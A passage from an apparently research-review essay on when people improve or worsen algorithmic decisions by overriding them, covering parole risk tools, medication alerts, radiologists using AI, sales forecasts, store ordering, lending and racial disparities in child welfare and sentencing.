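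An outside fact can therefore be true and relevant without justifying an exception. As with the custody disputes at the hotline, the formula's average already includes people with hidden strengths, so the fact has to be unusual as well as favourable. The Oregon test measured the committee's ratings, not how applicants would have done in the programme, so it doesn't show that the rule picked better students.

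Dawes and colleagues also explain why people are so confident about exceptions. It is usually easy to find a cause for something after it has happened. When a parolee reoffends, for example, people may learn that he had met up with old friends, and then believe that meeting old friends predicts reoffending. They don't notice the many parolees who met old friends and stayed out of trouble, because nothing happened that needed explaining.

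### Hiring managers

Managers sometimes want to hire applicants who did poorly on a job test. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode the test's recommendations made worse hires overall, as Angelova and colleagues report in their review of earlier work. This suggests that the managers' impressions of applicants misled them more often than they helped.

The finding is about managers who habitually overrode the algorithm, so some of their overrides may still have been good. A high override rate was a warning sign among these managers, but it was unrelated to skill among the judges in the bail study. An employer monitoring staff therefore can't assume that the people who override most are the ones who override badly.

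### Overrides in probation and corrections

Parole officials had a poor record at prediction before researchers began to study overrides. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. Interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects after meeting him and reading his file. Their ratings were almost unrelated to which parolees failed in the following year, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula with three variables reached 0.22, which is also weak.

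Probation officers usually start with the risk level a tool assigns to a person and may raise or lower it. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people on federal supervision in the United States in *Risk Assessment Overrides*. The federal tool scores each person on 15 factors and assigns one of four risk levels. Officers overrode the level for 10.6% of people, nearly always raising it. The new levels predicted arrests over the next two years less accurately than the original ones.

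Cohen and colleagues also review smaller studies by Wormith and colleagues (2012), Schmidt and colleagues (2016), McCafferty (2015), and Guay and Parent (2018). The table compares their results.

| Study | People assessed | Share overridden | Direction | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 Canadian adults | 35% for sex crimes, 15% for other crimes | Mostly up | Lower on every measure |
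| McCafferty | 11,008 young people in Ohio | 7% | Not reported in the review | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 388 young Canadians | 74% for sex crimes, 42% for other crimes | All up | Lower on every measure |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 Canadian adults | 6.5% | 144 down, 93 up | Lower among the people overridden |
| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 adults in the federal system | 10.6% | Nearly all up | Lower |

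These studies usually measure accuracy as the chance that a person who reoffends has a higher risk level than a person who does not, with ties counting as half. Overrides can reduce it. Suppose 100 people are rated low risk, of whom 10 will reoffend, and 100 are rated high risk, of whom 40 will. Accuracy is 0.70. An officer then moves 20 people from low to high, and 2 of them reoffend, the same 10% rate as in the rest of the low group. Accuracy falls to 0.66 because 18 people who do not reoffend are now rated high risk. The move would improve accuracy only if more than 5 of the 20 reoffended.

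Federal officers seem to have made overrides of this kind. In an earlier study of 58,524 people in the same system, Cohen and two colleagues found that those with an override reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original risk level. What the officers had noticed about these people therefore did not separate them from the rest of the group in how likely they were to reoffend.

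The evidence that overrides make the levels worse predictors of arrest is strong, since it comes from several tools and two countries. It is less clear that the officers were using outside information badly. Slightly more than half of the federal overrides followed standing policies, mainly for people convicted of sex offences, so in those cases officers were applying a rule about a known fact. Such policies may also aim to prevent rare but terrible crimes. Cohen and colleagues counted any new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour, so an override for someone who is unlikely to be arrested but might do great harm looks like a mistake on their measure.

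The remaining overrides were discretionary, and each required a written justification and a supervisor's approval. Those checks may have prevented some bad overrides, but overrides as a whole still reduced accuracy.

### Stricter supervision in Georgia

A study of parole in Georgia seems to contradict these findings. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) used records of people released from prison on parole between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10. The recommendation was standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. Parole officers could choose a stricter or more lenient level.

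The main analysis covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to one of the cut-offs.

| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose more lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

After adjusting for differences in background, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that rearrest rates were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower after a stricter override. More lenient overrides made no detectable difference. They conclude that officers were good at finding people who would benefit from closer supervision and could relax supervision for others without raising crime.

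In Georgia, an override recorded a different opinion about risk and also changed how officers treated the person, so at least three explanations fit the fall from 62% to 55%. The figures below for the officers' choices are invented.

| How officers chose people for stricter supervision | Rearrests if they had followed the recommendation | Effect of stricter supervision | Rearrests observed |
|---|---|---|---|
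| At random | 62% | −7 points | 55% |
| They spotted people at higher risk | 70% | −15 points | 55% |
| They picked people at lower risk | 55% | None | 55% |

Officers knew something useful about risk only in the second row. In the first, stricter supervision would have worked equally well for anyone, so a rule that raised the supervision level for every fifth person would have achieved the same result. In the third, the officers' choices had no effect.

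Assamidanov and Powell consider the third explanation unlikely. They argue that officers raise supervision for people they expect to reoffend, so the true benefit is probably larger than the estimate. But people who received stricter supervision were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes, though more for violent ones. Officers may have been responding to the seriousness of past crimes rather than the chance of another arrest. Assamidanov and Powell say officers were assigned to parolees at random, but their regression compares people whose officer overrode the recommendation with people whose officer followed it, and officers did not make that choice at random.

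The results for lenient overrides are weak evidence that officers picked people who could manage with less supervision. If stricter supervision prevents rearrests, easing it should normally cause some, but the estimates for lenient overrides make a rise of five points unlikely. The same result would also make sense if the level of supervision mattered little and the lower rearrest rate after stricter overrides came from differences between the people.

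It is also uncertain how much of what officers notice is missing from the algorithm. Georgia's Department of Community Supervision reports on its web page *Our Research* that officers told researchers in focus groups they look for unemployment, missed requirements, substance use and risky friends. Assamidanov and Powell list employment and social support among the facts such risk scores use. An officer who raises the level because a parolee is out of work may be counting the same fact twice.

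The Georgia and federal results conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies judged overrides by different standards. In the federal study, Cohen and colleagues tested whether people whom officers moved to a higher supervision level were arrested more often, as the higher level implies. In Georgia, Assamidanov and Powell tested whether they were arrested less often, as one would hope if supervision works. Among Georgians recommended for high supervision, 56% of those whom officers moved up were arrested again, compared with 63% of those who stayed at that level. These overrides fail by the federal standard, because the people moved up were rearrested less often. But supervision that works can prevent arrests and so make a good override look mistaken, just as a hotline investigation can when it prevents a further report.

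## What do overrides in medicine, retail and lending show?

Radiologists and sales forecasters are easier to evaluate than parole officers, because a radiologist's opinion doesn't change the X-ray and a forecast has little effect on how much customers want to buy. Hospitals and companies have also allowed experiments in which researchers controlled what workers knew or whether they could override the algorithm.

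### Medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as a dangerous interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

Doctors override most medication alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011 at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers accepted only 40%, even though the alerts had been screened to keep unimportant ones to a minimum. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts.

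A doctor may well know something that the software doesn't use, such as that the patient has taken two drugs together for years without harm despite a warning against combining them, or has safely taken a drug that the record lists as an allergy. With alerts about kidney function, the doctor is less likely to have outside information that matters, because these alerts usually rely on a blood test already in the record. A doctor who overrides one because the result doesn't look too bad is mostly giving different weight to information the software already uses. Doctors often override these alerts too, so Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied the reasons doctors select when they do so, in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*.

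Reviewers in the Harvard study examined eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68%) appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harm such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome (a dangerous drug reaction).

Whether such a record is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Doctors made about 2.1 appropriate overrides for every inappropriate one. If a wrong override does more than 2.1 times as much harm as needlessly changing a prescription, these patients would have been better off if their doctors had obeyed every alert in the sample. The reviewers assessed the decisions but not what later happened to the patients, so we can't tell from the study whether obeying every alert would have been better.

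The 68% is also weak evidence of what the doctors knew. If 68% of all alerts were irrelevant to the patient, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have a 68% rate of appropriate overrides. Testing for knowledge requires comparing the alerts doctors overrode with the ones they accepted. If doctors can tell which alerts are relevant, the accepted ones should be relevant more often.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) sampled cases in which physicians accepted or overrode 20 frequently overridden alerts. Many doctors cancelled an order after an alert and later prescribed the same drug again, so the study counted a repeat prescription within 48 hours as an override. A log that records only the first response will undercount overrides.

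### What a patient's history added to an X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) directly measured the value of outside information. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, an image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays, gave a probability for each of several conditions. It had no information about the patients beyond the images.

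Radiologists normally also have a clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, which can help them interpret an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung may be pus from pneumonia, and a persistent cough makes that more likely. If the patient has no cough, the patch is more likely to be blood, which can be a sign of cancer.

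The radiologists worked under four conditions, in which they saw:

- the X-ray alone;
- the X-ray and the history;
- the X-ray and the AI's predictions;
- all three.

They estimated the probability of each condition and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists at another hospital as the correct answer. The main results concern two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

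Radiologists' average error fell by 4.0% when they had the patient's history but did not fall when they had the AI's predictions, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Showing them the AI's predictions had no detectable effect on how useful the history was.

The history therefore gave radiologists information the AI lacked, and it helped modestly. Some of that benefit may be illusory. The five specialists had read the same histories, so radiologists who also read them might agree with the specialists more often without being more accurate. The AI may also lack this information only temporarily. Histories are hard to use for training mainly because someone must check the text by hand to protect patients' privacy.

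### Counting the same X-ray twice

Seeing the AI's predictions did not help radiologists overall, even though they took the predictions into account. Their estimates were 18.3% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions. They did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. It uses odds, so a probability of 40% becomes 40 to 60, or 0.67:

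log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The AI evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. For an ideal radiologist, b and d both equal 1, and the factor includes only what the AI adds to what she has already seen. The best-fitting formula for real radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, as if the AI had not looked at the same X-ray.

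An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and estimates a probability of 50%, which is odds of 1. The AI predicts 40%, which multiplies the odds implied by the 10% base rate by 6, from 0.11 to 0.67. According to the fitted formula, the radiologist's odds rise from 1 to 6 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.6, and her estimate rises to 61%.

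But the AI's 40% probably reflects the same shadow and is lower than her own estimate, so it should either leave her estimate unchanged or lower it slightly. The radiologists in the experiment made this type of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, those who saw it gave higher probabilities than those who didn't, although a correct calculation would have lowered their estimates.

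The experiment shows that workers can have useful outside information and still be poor at deciding when to depart from a model. The radiologists had to separate what only they knew from what the AI had already used, and most of what they knew came from the same image. The child protection teams in Colorado had an easier task, because the score summarised the family's history and the allegation was new. That may be one reason the score helped the teams while the AI didn't help the radiologists, though the settings differ in many other ways.

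Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a radiologist who combined both sources perfectly would score 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Real radiologists did not achieve this, so the researchers calculate that it would be best to give most X-rays to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist with AI. Radiologists would still read about half the X-rays if missing a condition were harmful enough. These results come from one image classifier. The radiologists had prepared with written instructions, a video and 50 example patients, but training that taught them to allow for the overlap might work better.

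### Sales forecasts

Companies that make or sell thousands of products usually use software to forecast each product's sales from its sales history. Managers then meet to review the important forecasts and change some of them. They may know about a coming promotion, a customer's plans or the weather forecast, none of which is in the sales history.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Managers' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while smaller ones often reduced it. Managers were much more successful when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it.

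The figures in the table come from Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues' 2006 working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*. Three of the four companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly.

| Adjustment | Share in the wrong direction | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 34% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
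| Manufacturers, downward | 28% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 51% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 21% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

A forecast adjustment differs from a yes-or-no override because its size matters as well as its direction. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 and the true figure is 120. Any adjusted forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement, so a manager who correctly expects an increase makes the forecast worse only by raising it by more than 40. The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the average error from 29% to 40%, because a minority of them were far too large.

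Small adjustments failed mainly because managers often got the direction wrong. When the manufacturers' managers made a smaller-than-usual upward adjustment, sales exceeded the software's forecast 55% of the time, little better than chance. For larger upward adjustments, the figure was 74%. At the retailer, the figures were 36% and 61%.

Fildes and colleagues suggest that managers make large changes only when they have reliable information, such as the date of a promotion, and smaller ones when they are less sure. This is plausible, but the data record only the size of each change, not the reason for it. Laboratory experiments that the researchers review give this explanation some support. People who know about a real event the software has missed tend to improve its forecast if their information is reliable. People with no such information adjust forecasts anyway, partly because they see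 patterns in random variation.

The poor record of upward adjustments seems to come from optimism. Sales and marketing staff attend the forecasting meetings, and they may want to believe that a promotion will work. In an earlier study of a large multinational, 92% of forecasters said company politics influenced their forecasts. Some upward adjustments may therefore have reflected goals other than accuracy more than knowledge of demand.

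*Forecast value added in demand planning* analyses later data, about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, and similarly finds that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, and large downward ones were among the most useful.

Even when adjustments improve forecasts, the reason may be poor software more than managers' knowledge. The retailer's downward adjustments cut the median error from 25.0% to 20.9%. Repeating the previous week's sales, which required none of the managers' knowledge, would have cut it to 14.7%. The managers were right that the software's forecasts were too high, but the best evidence of this was already in the software's data.

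### Store orders and empty shelves

Supermarket managers also override software that proposes how much of each product to order. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets and found that managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

The pattern of changes suggested that managers were allowing for two things the software ignored. One was the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, which is harder to fit in on a busy day. The other was the extra sales a store can make by keeping products in stock. Both were outside information because the software had no variable for them, but they applied all the time and followed from features such as the number of items in a case and the space on the shelf, rather than being surprising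 facts about one product on one day.

Van Donselaar and colleagues could therefore program the software to make the same changes. The new method spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. Meehl's broken leg is the opposite case, because it is too rare for any formula to learn.

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a study of perishable products at an upmarket European chain, shows how managers can be misled by what they have seen themselves. It compares orders for products that had sold out in the previous week with orders for products that had not.

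| | Proposals | Manager ordered less | Manager ordered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent sell-out | 9,361 | 14.6% | 6.1% |
| Recent sell-out | 1,982 | 20.7% | 3.5% |

After a product sold out, managers became more likely to order less of it than the software proposed, though one would expect them to order more. The study attributes this to managers confusing sales with demand. Suppose a shop sells out of its 20 cartons of strawberries by early afternoon. Software that accounts for the hours without stock might estimate demand at 35, while the manager remembers selling 20 and thinks the proposed order is too high.

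These reductions were especially likely to cause another sell-out, which again hid how many cartons customers wanted. The problem resembles the missing outcomes in bail cases. The manager's fact was true and easy to check, but she misinterpreted it.

### Merchants and packers

Accurate forecasts matter to a business only as a means to an end, so a field experiment at a car parts retailer measured profit. Merchants could override the software's recommendations because they might have information it lacked. For instance, a supplier might tell a merchant that garages have started to ask for a new part.

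Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants' overrides of software recommendations reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profitability for products with growing sales and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Growing products have a short sales history, so the software had less data to learn from and a merchant's knowledge could make more difference.

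Discretion did better in a later experiment at a chain selling spare parts. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, rather than the algorithm's final decision. This raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The gain probably didn't come from a few new products, since only 521 of the 17,476 products in the data were in the growth stage.

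One possible reason for the difference is that merchants in the later experiment supplied only their view of demand, while the algorithm still weighed the costs of holding stock. But no experiment compared the two arrangements directly, and the software, products or merchants may also have differed. Kesavan and colleagues add that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily increase profit, which is a reason for caution about studies that measure only accuracy.

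Packers at Alibaba Group's warehouses receive instructions about which box to use and the order in which to pack the items. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages and that packing took longer as a result.

Sun and colleagues divide these departures into two types. In an information deviation, the packer finds a better solution by using information that the algorithm lacks. She might know that a soft item will fold around a hard one. In a complexity deviation, the algorithm's solution may work in theory, but the packer can't work out how to carry it out in a reasonable time, perhaps because the items fit in only one arrangement. She then takes a larger box.

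Sun and colleagues designed a new algorithm that accounted for likely deviations. They randomly assigned orders to it or to the original. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The experiment tested whether a company can learn from overrides. It didn't forbid them, so it can't show how much time the company would have saved or lost if packers had always followed the instructions.

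### Lenders

A business lender may have dealt with a customer for years and know things that no credit score includes, such as the loss of a major contract last week. In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested whether lenders used such knowledge well. The lenders relied on another company's software, which produced a credit score and recommended how much credit to give each customer.

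Costello and colleagues worked with the software company to add a slider that let lenders build their own judgment into the credit score, and randomly gave it to half of them. According to *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021), the slider led lenders to depart from the recommended credit limits, and afterwards late payments fell more and customers placed larger orders.

Fewer late payments and larger orders are more persuasive together than either is alone, because a lender can reduce late payments by giving everyone less credit, or win larger orders by giving everyone more. Achieving both suggests that lenders gave more credit to the right customers. However, a higher limit may itself make it easier for a customer to pay on time and order more, even if the lender had no special knowledge of that customer.

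At a company based in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses, loan officers made decisions alone from 2016 to 2020 and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Since then, the model has processed every application before an officer makes the final decision, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues describe in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. Officers' written comments mention the applicant firm's prospects, support from the owner's family, referrals, and explanations for lawsuits or unusual cash flows, according to *AI-assisted Lending*, a discussion of the research. The data may already include a lawsuit that counts against an applicant, but it usually won't include the explanation.

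Loan officers may also need encouragement to use what they know. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which officers made more accurate decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

The evidence from car loans is less encouraging. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment, compared loans that an algorithm approved with loans that went through human underwriters. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. Underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was wider where the underwriters' own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's, so part of it may reflect different goals rather than poor judgment. The underwriters didn't see the algorithm's decisions, so the experiment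 doesn't show what they would have done with them.

### Specific facts, quick feedback and weak models

Specific facts seem to matter. Radiologists did better with the patient's history, and managers' large adjustments did better than their small ones. The empty strawberry shelf was also a specific fact that anyone could check, but unlike Meehl's broken leg, it was easy to misinterpret. A manager who knows the date of a promotion still has to guess how much it will sell, and upward adjustments often went wrong at that step.

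The evidence for quick feedback is weaker. The manufacturers' managers learned each month how their forecasts had turned out. After an adjustment in the wrong direction, 33% of their next adjustments were also in the wrong direction, compared with 32% of all adjustments, so they don't seem to have learned from the mistake. The retailer's managers got feedback every week and did worse with upward adjustments. In a laboratory experiment that Fildes and colleagues cite, people kept making harmful adjustments even when the screen showed they were losing money on them.

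However, none of the field studies varied the speed of feedback, and the retailer also differed from the manufacturers in its products and software. Feedback may still help when it is complete. A supermarket manager gets feedback within days, but it leaves out customers who wanted a product and found the shelf empty.

People have more room to improve on a weak model. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a manager who follows an algorithm's price unless it exceeds a limit she has set. Suppose the algorithm recommends that a petrol station charge $5.10 a gallon, and the manager caps the price at $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80. Chen, Hu and Li prove that such a cap usually adds nothing if the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the manager's rule does not. It can help if the algorithm doesn't account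 for competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or has faulty data.

The merchants' success with growing products fits this theory, as does the Allegheny County call screeners' success in making up for faulty scores. Radiologists also did better than the AI when the AI was uncertain. A model is not necessarily weak on unusual cases, though. Complex car loans were harder for people, but the algorithm did about as well on them as on simple ones.

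It is impossible to say whether merchants succeeded with new products because they had outside information or because the model was weak. A short sales history makes the software's forecast unreliable, and merchants are likely to have heard something about a new product from its supplier. If the short history is the main reason their overrides help, the benefit will end after a year or two of sales, but if the main reason is what suppliers tell them, it could last as long as the software lacks that information.

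To separate the two, an experiment would have to vary both what workers know and whether they may override. Agarwal and colleagues varied the information but let every radiologist override the AI, while the experiments with merchants varied whether they could override but not the information they had. Another approach is to improve the model and see whether people can still outperform it. Van Donselaar and colleagues came closest to this. Once their software accounted for shelf-filling and lost sales, it did better than the managers who had been correcting it.

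## When do overrides reduce racial disparities, and when do they add to them?

Overrides that improve decisions on average can still help one group more than another. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Overrides are one reason, because they can make the final decision differ from the algorithm's recommendation.

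### How overrides change a gap

Let r be the share of a group's reports that the algorithm recommends investigating. Workers close a share d of those reports anyway, and investigate a share u of the reports it recommends closing. The share of the group's reports that they investigate is

r × (1 − d) + (1 − r) × u

The invented figures below show how overrides can create a gap or remove one.

| | Recommended for investigation (r) | Closed anyway (d) | Investigated anyway (u) | Investigated in the end |
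|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores: Black families | 50% | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Equal scores: white families | 50% | 40% | 10% | 35% |
| Unequal scores: Black families | 70% | 40% | 10% | 45% |
| Unequal scores: white families | 50% | 20% | 10% | 45% |

In the top two rows, the algorithm treats both groups alike, but workers give white families the benefit of the doubt twice as often, which opens a gap of 10 percentage points. In the bottom two rows, workers do the reverse and close a gap of 20 points.

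Overrides can also narrow a gap when workers ignore race. If d and u are the same for both groups, the gap in decisions equals the gap in recommendations multiplied by (1 − d − u). With d at 40% and u at 20%, a 20-point gap shrinks to 8 points, even if workers choose which recommendations to override at random. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that workers knew something about the families most disadvantaged by the scores.

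### Screeners compared with the AFST alone

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared Allegheny County screeners' decisions with those the AFST's scores alone would have produced. In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that the data identified some children more than once, and recommended a better way to exclude families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole analysis with new data in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper. The number of children in the period after the tool's launch fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

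| Decision rule, 2016 to 2018 | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every child with a high score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners using the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The original analysis had gaps of about 20 and 9 points, so the main result survived the change of data.

Screeners investigated fewer children than the rule would have, which could explain part of the difference. But a stricter rule covering only children whose scores trigger the mandatory flag would lead to investigations of 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That 11.7-point gap is still wider than the screeners' gap, even though the stricter rule would lead to investigations of far fewer children.

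It is less clear how screeners narrowed the gap. The rates in the table would be almost exactly the same if screeners had closed 37% of high-scoring reports and investigated 23% of the others, regardless of race. The table alone therefore can't show that screeners recognised unfairly high scores.

The reanalysis reversed the comparison of accuracy, which was measured against the removals that the AFST predicts. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and screeners with the tool for 46.5%. In the reanalysis, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and screeners with the tool for 50.4%.

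Stapleton and colleagues decline to conclude from this that the screeners were more accurate. The result reversed after a change in data cleaning, so it could reverse again. Removals are also a poor measure of screeners' accuracy, because screeners were mostly judging immediate safety and their own decisions can lead to removals.

### Screeners before and after the AFST

The county never planned to let the tool decide alone, so that alternative is hypothetical. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) instead study how the tool changed the decisions people were already making. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the AFST under contract to the county and still work with it.

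The study covers 79,725 reports between January 2010 and September 2019 for which staff could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and 3.1 points smaller afterwards.

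The gap fell most for reports with scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points, or 65%. Most of these reports triggered the default to investigate. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, but the reduction lasted among those with the highest scores. This suggests that the default did more to narrow the gap than the score itself. The county's summary, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, reports a larger reduction, 83%, for the highest scores, but it doesn't cite the research behind that figure.

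Racial gaps also varied much less between screeners after the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues measured the gap for each of 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 reports both before and after the introduction. Several had very large gaps beforehand.

The racial gap in removals within three months fell by about half. For this outcome, the researchers could use as a comparison group the allegations that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Relative to those cases, the gap fell by 1.7 points, though the estimate is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

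Investigators don't see the score, so the tool could affect removals only by changing which families they visited. The share of reports that staff closed and that were followed by a removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool mainly added high-risk white families to the investigations. If so, the gap narrowed at least partly because staff found more white children in danger, not only because they left more Black families alone.

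### Why the two findings are compatible

A tool could narrow the racial gap in people's decisions even if its own scores have a wide one. In the invented example below, 60% of reports about Black families have high scores, compared with 40% of reports about white families.

| Who decides | High-scoring reports investigated | Other reports investigated | All reports investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
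| Staff before the tool | Black 65%, white 55% | Black 40%, white 35% | Black 55%, white 43% | 12 points |
| Staff with the tool | 70% in both groups | 35% in both groups | Black 56%, white 49% | 7 points |
| The tool alone | 100% in both groups | None | Black 60%, white 40% | 20 points |

The tool helps staff treat families with the same score alike, which removes one source of the racial gap. The other source is the difference in scores between racial groups, which contributes more to the gap when staff follow the scores more closely. Staff who follow the scores loosely can therefore produce a smaller gap than either the tool alone or the old system.

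The order is the same in Allegheny, where the reanalysis by Stapleton and colleagues found a racial gap of 7.8 points before the tool, 7.1 with it and 17.9 for the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues report a much larger fall after the tool was introduced, of 3.3 points rather than 0.7. Their data start five years earlier and count reports instead of children, which may explain some of the difference. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, although neither study suggests that the tool widened the gap. The Colorado trial also found smaller racial gaps, but it included too few Black children for the result to be conclusive.

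Even with the tool, staff remained about 3 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child's report than a white child's report with the same score. Together, the two studies suggest that screeners narrowed the AFST's gap by following its scores loosely for everyone, rather than by being more lenient towards Black families.

### Lenient recommendations in Kentucky

In Allegheny, the strongest recommendation was to investigate, and following it more closely narrowed the racial gap. Kentucky's 2011 law instead recommended the lenient option, no money bail, for people with low or moderate risk, and judges followed it unevenly. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges heard the risk level but not the exact score.

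Albright compared the effects by race in the March 2024 version of the Kentucky paper, using 142,089 bail decisions. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, and the difference also appeared among defendants with identical scores.

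If every decision had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more Black defendants had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points.

Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In an invented example, one judge follows 60% of lenient recommendations and sees 95 white defendants and 5 Black ones. A second judge follows 40% and sees 50 of each. Neither judge treats the two groups differently, but 53% of the white defendants avoid money bail and only 42% of the Black defendants do.

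In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black. Judges whose caseloads had a 10 percentage point higher share of Black defendants responded to the recommendation by about 4 percentage points less. Albright suggests that these judges may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection if a released defendant was arrested again. Other explanations are possible, since the relationship is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for whether the county is rural.

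Outside information probably explains little of this gap, because a judge who discounts the recommendation for everybody isn't responding to facts about a particular defendant. The finding is provisional, because the abstract and conclusion of Albright's April 2025 version no longer report that the recommendation affected Black and white defendants differently.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In Virginia, the gap did appear within the same judge's decisions. Courts there adopted a risk score for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, which recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases.

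The scores put Black defendants at a disadvantage. Among people with the same sentence under the state's guidelines, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get a low score. The inputs that contributed most to the gap were past incarceration, employment, gender and marital status.

Overrides added to Black defendants' disadvantage. According to the online appendix (2023) to the published article, they received sentences about 27% longer than other defendants with the same risk score. The difference was still about 12% among defendants with the same guidelines sentence and judge.

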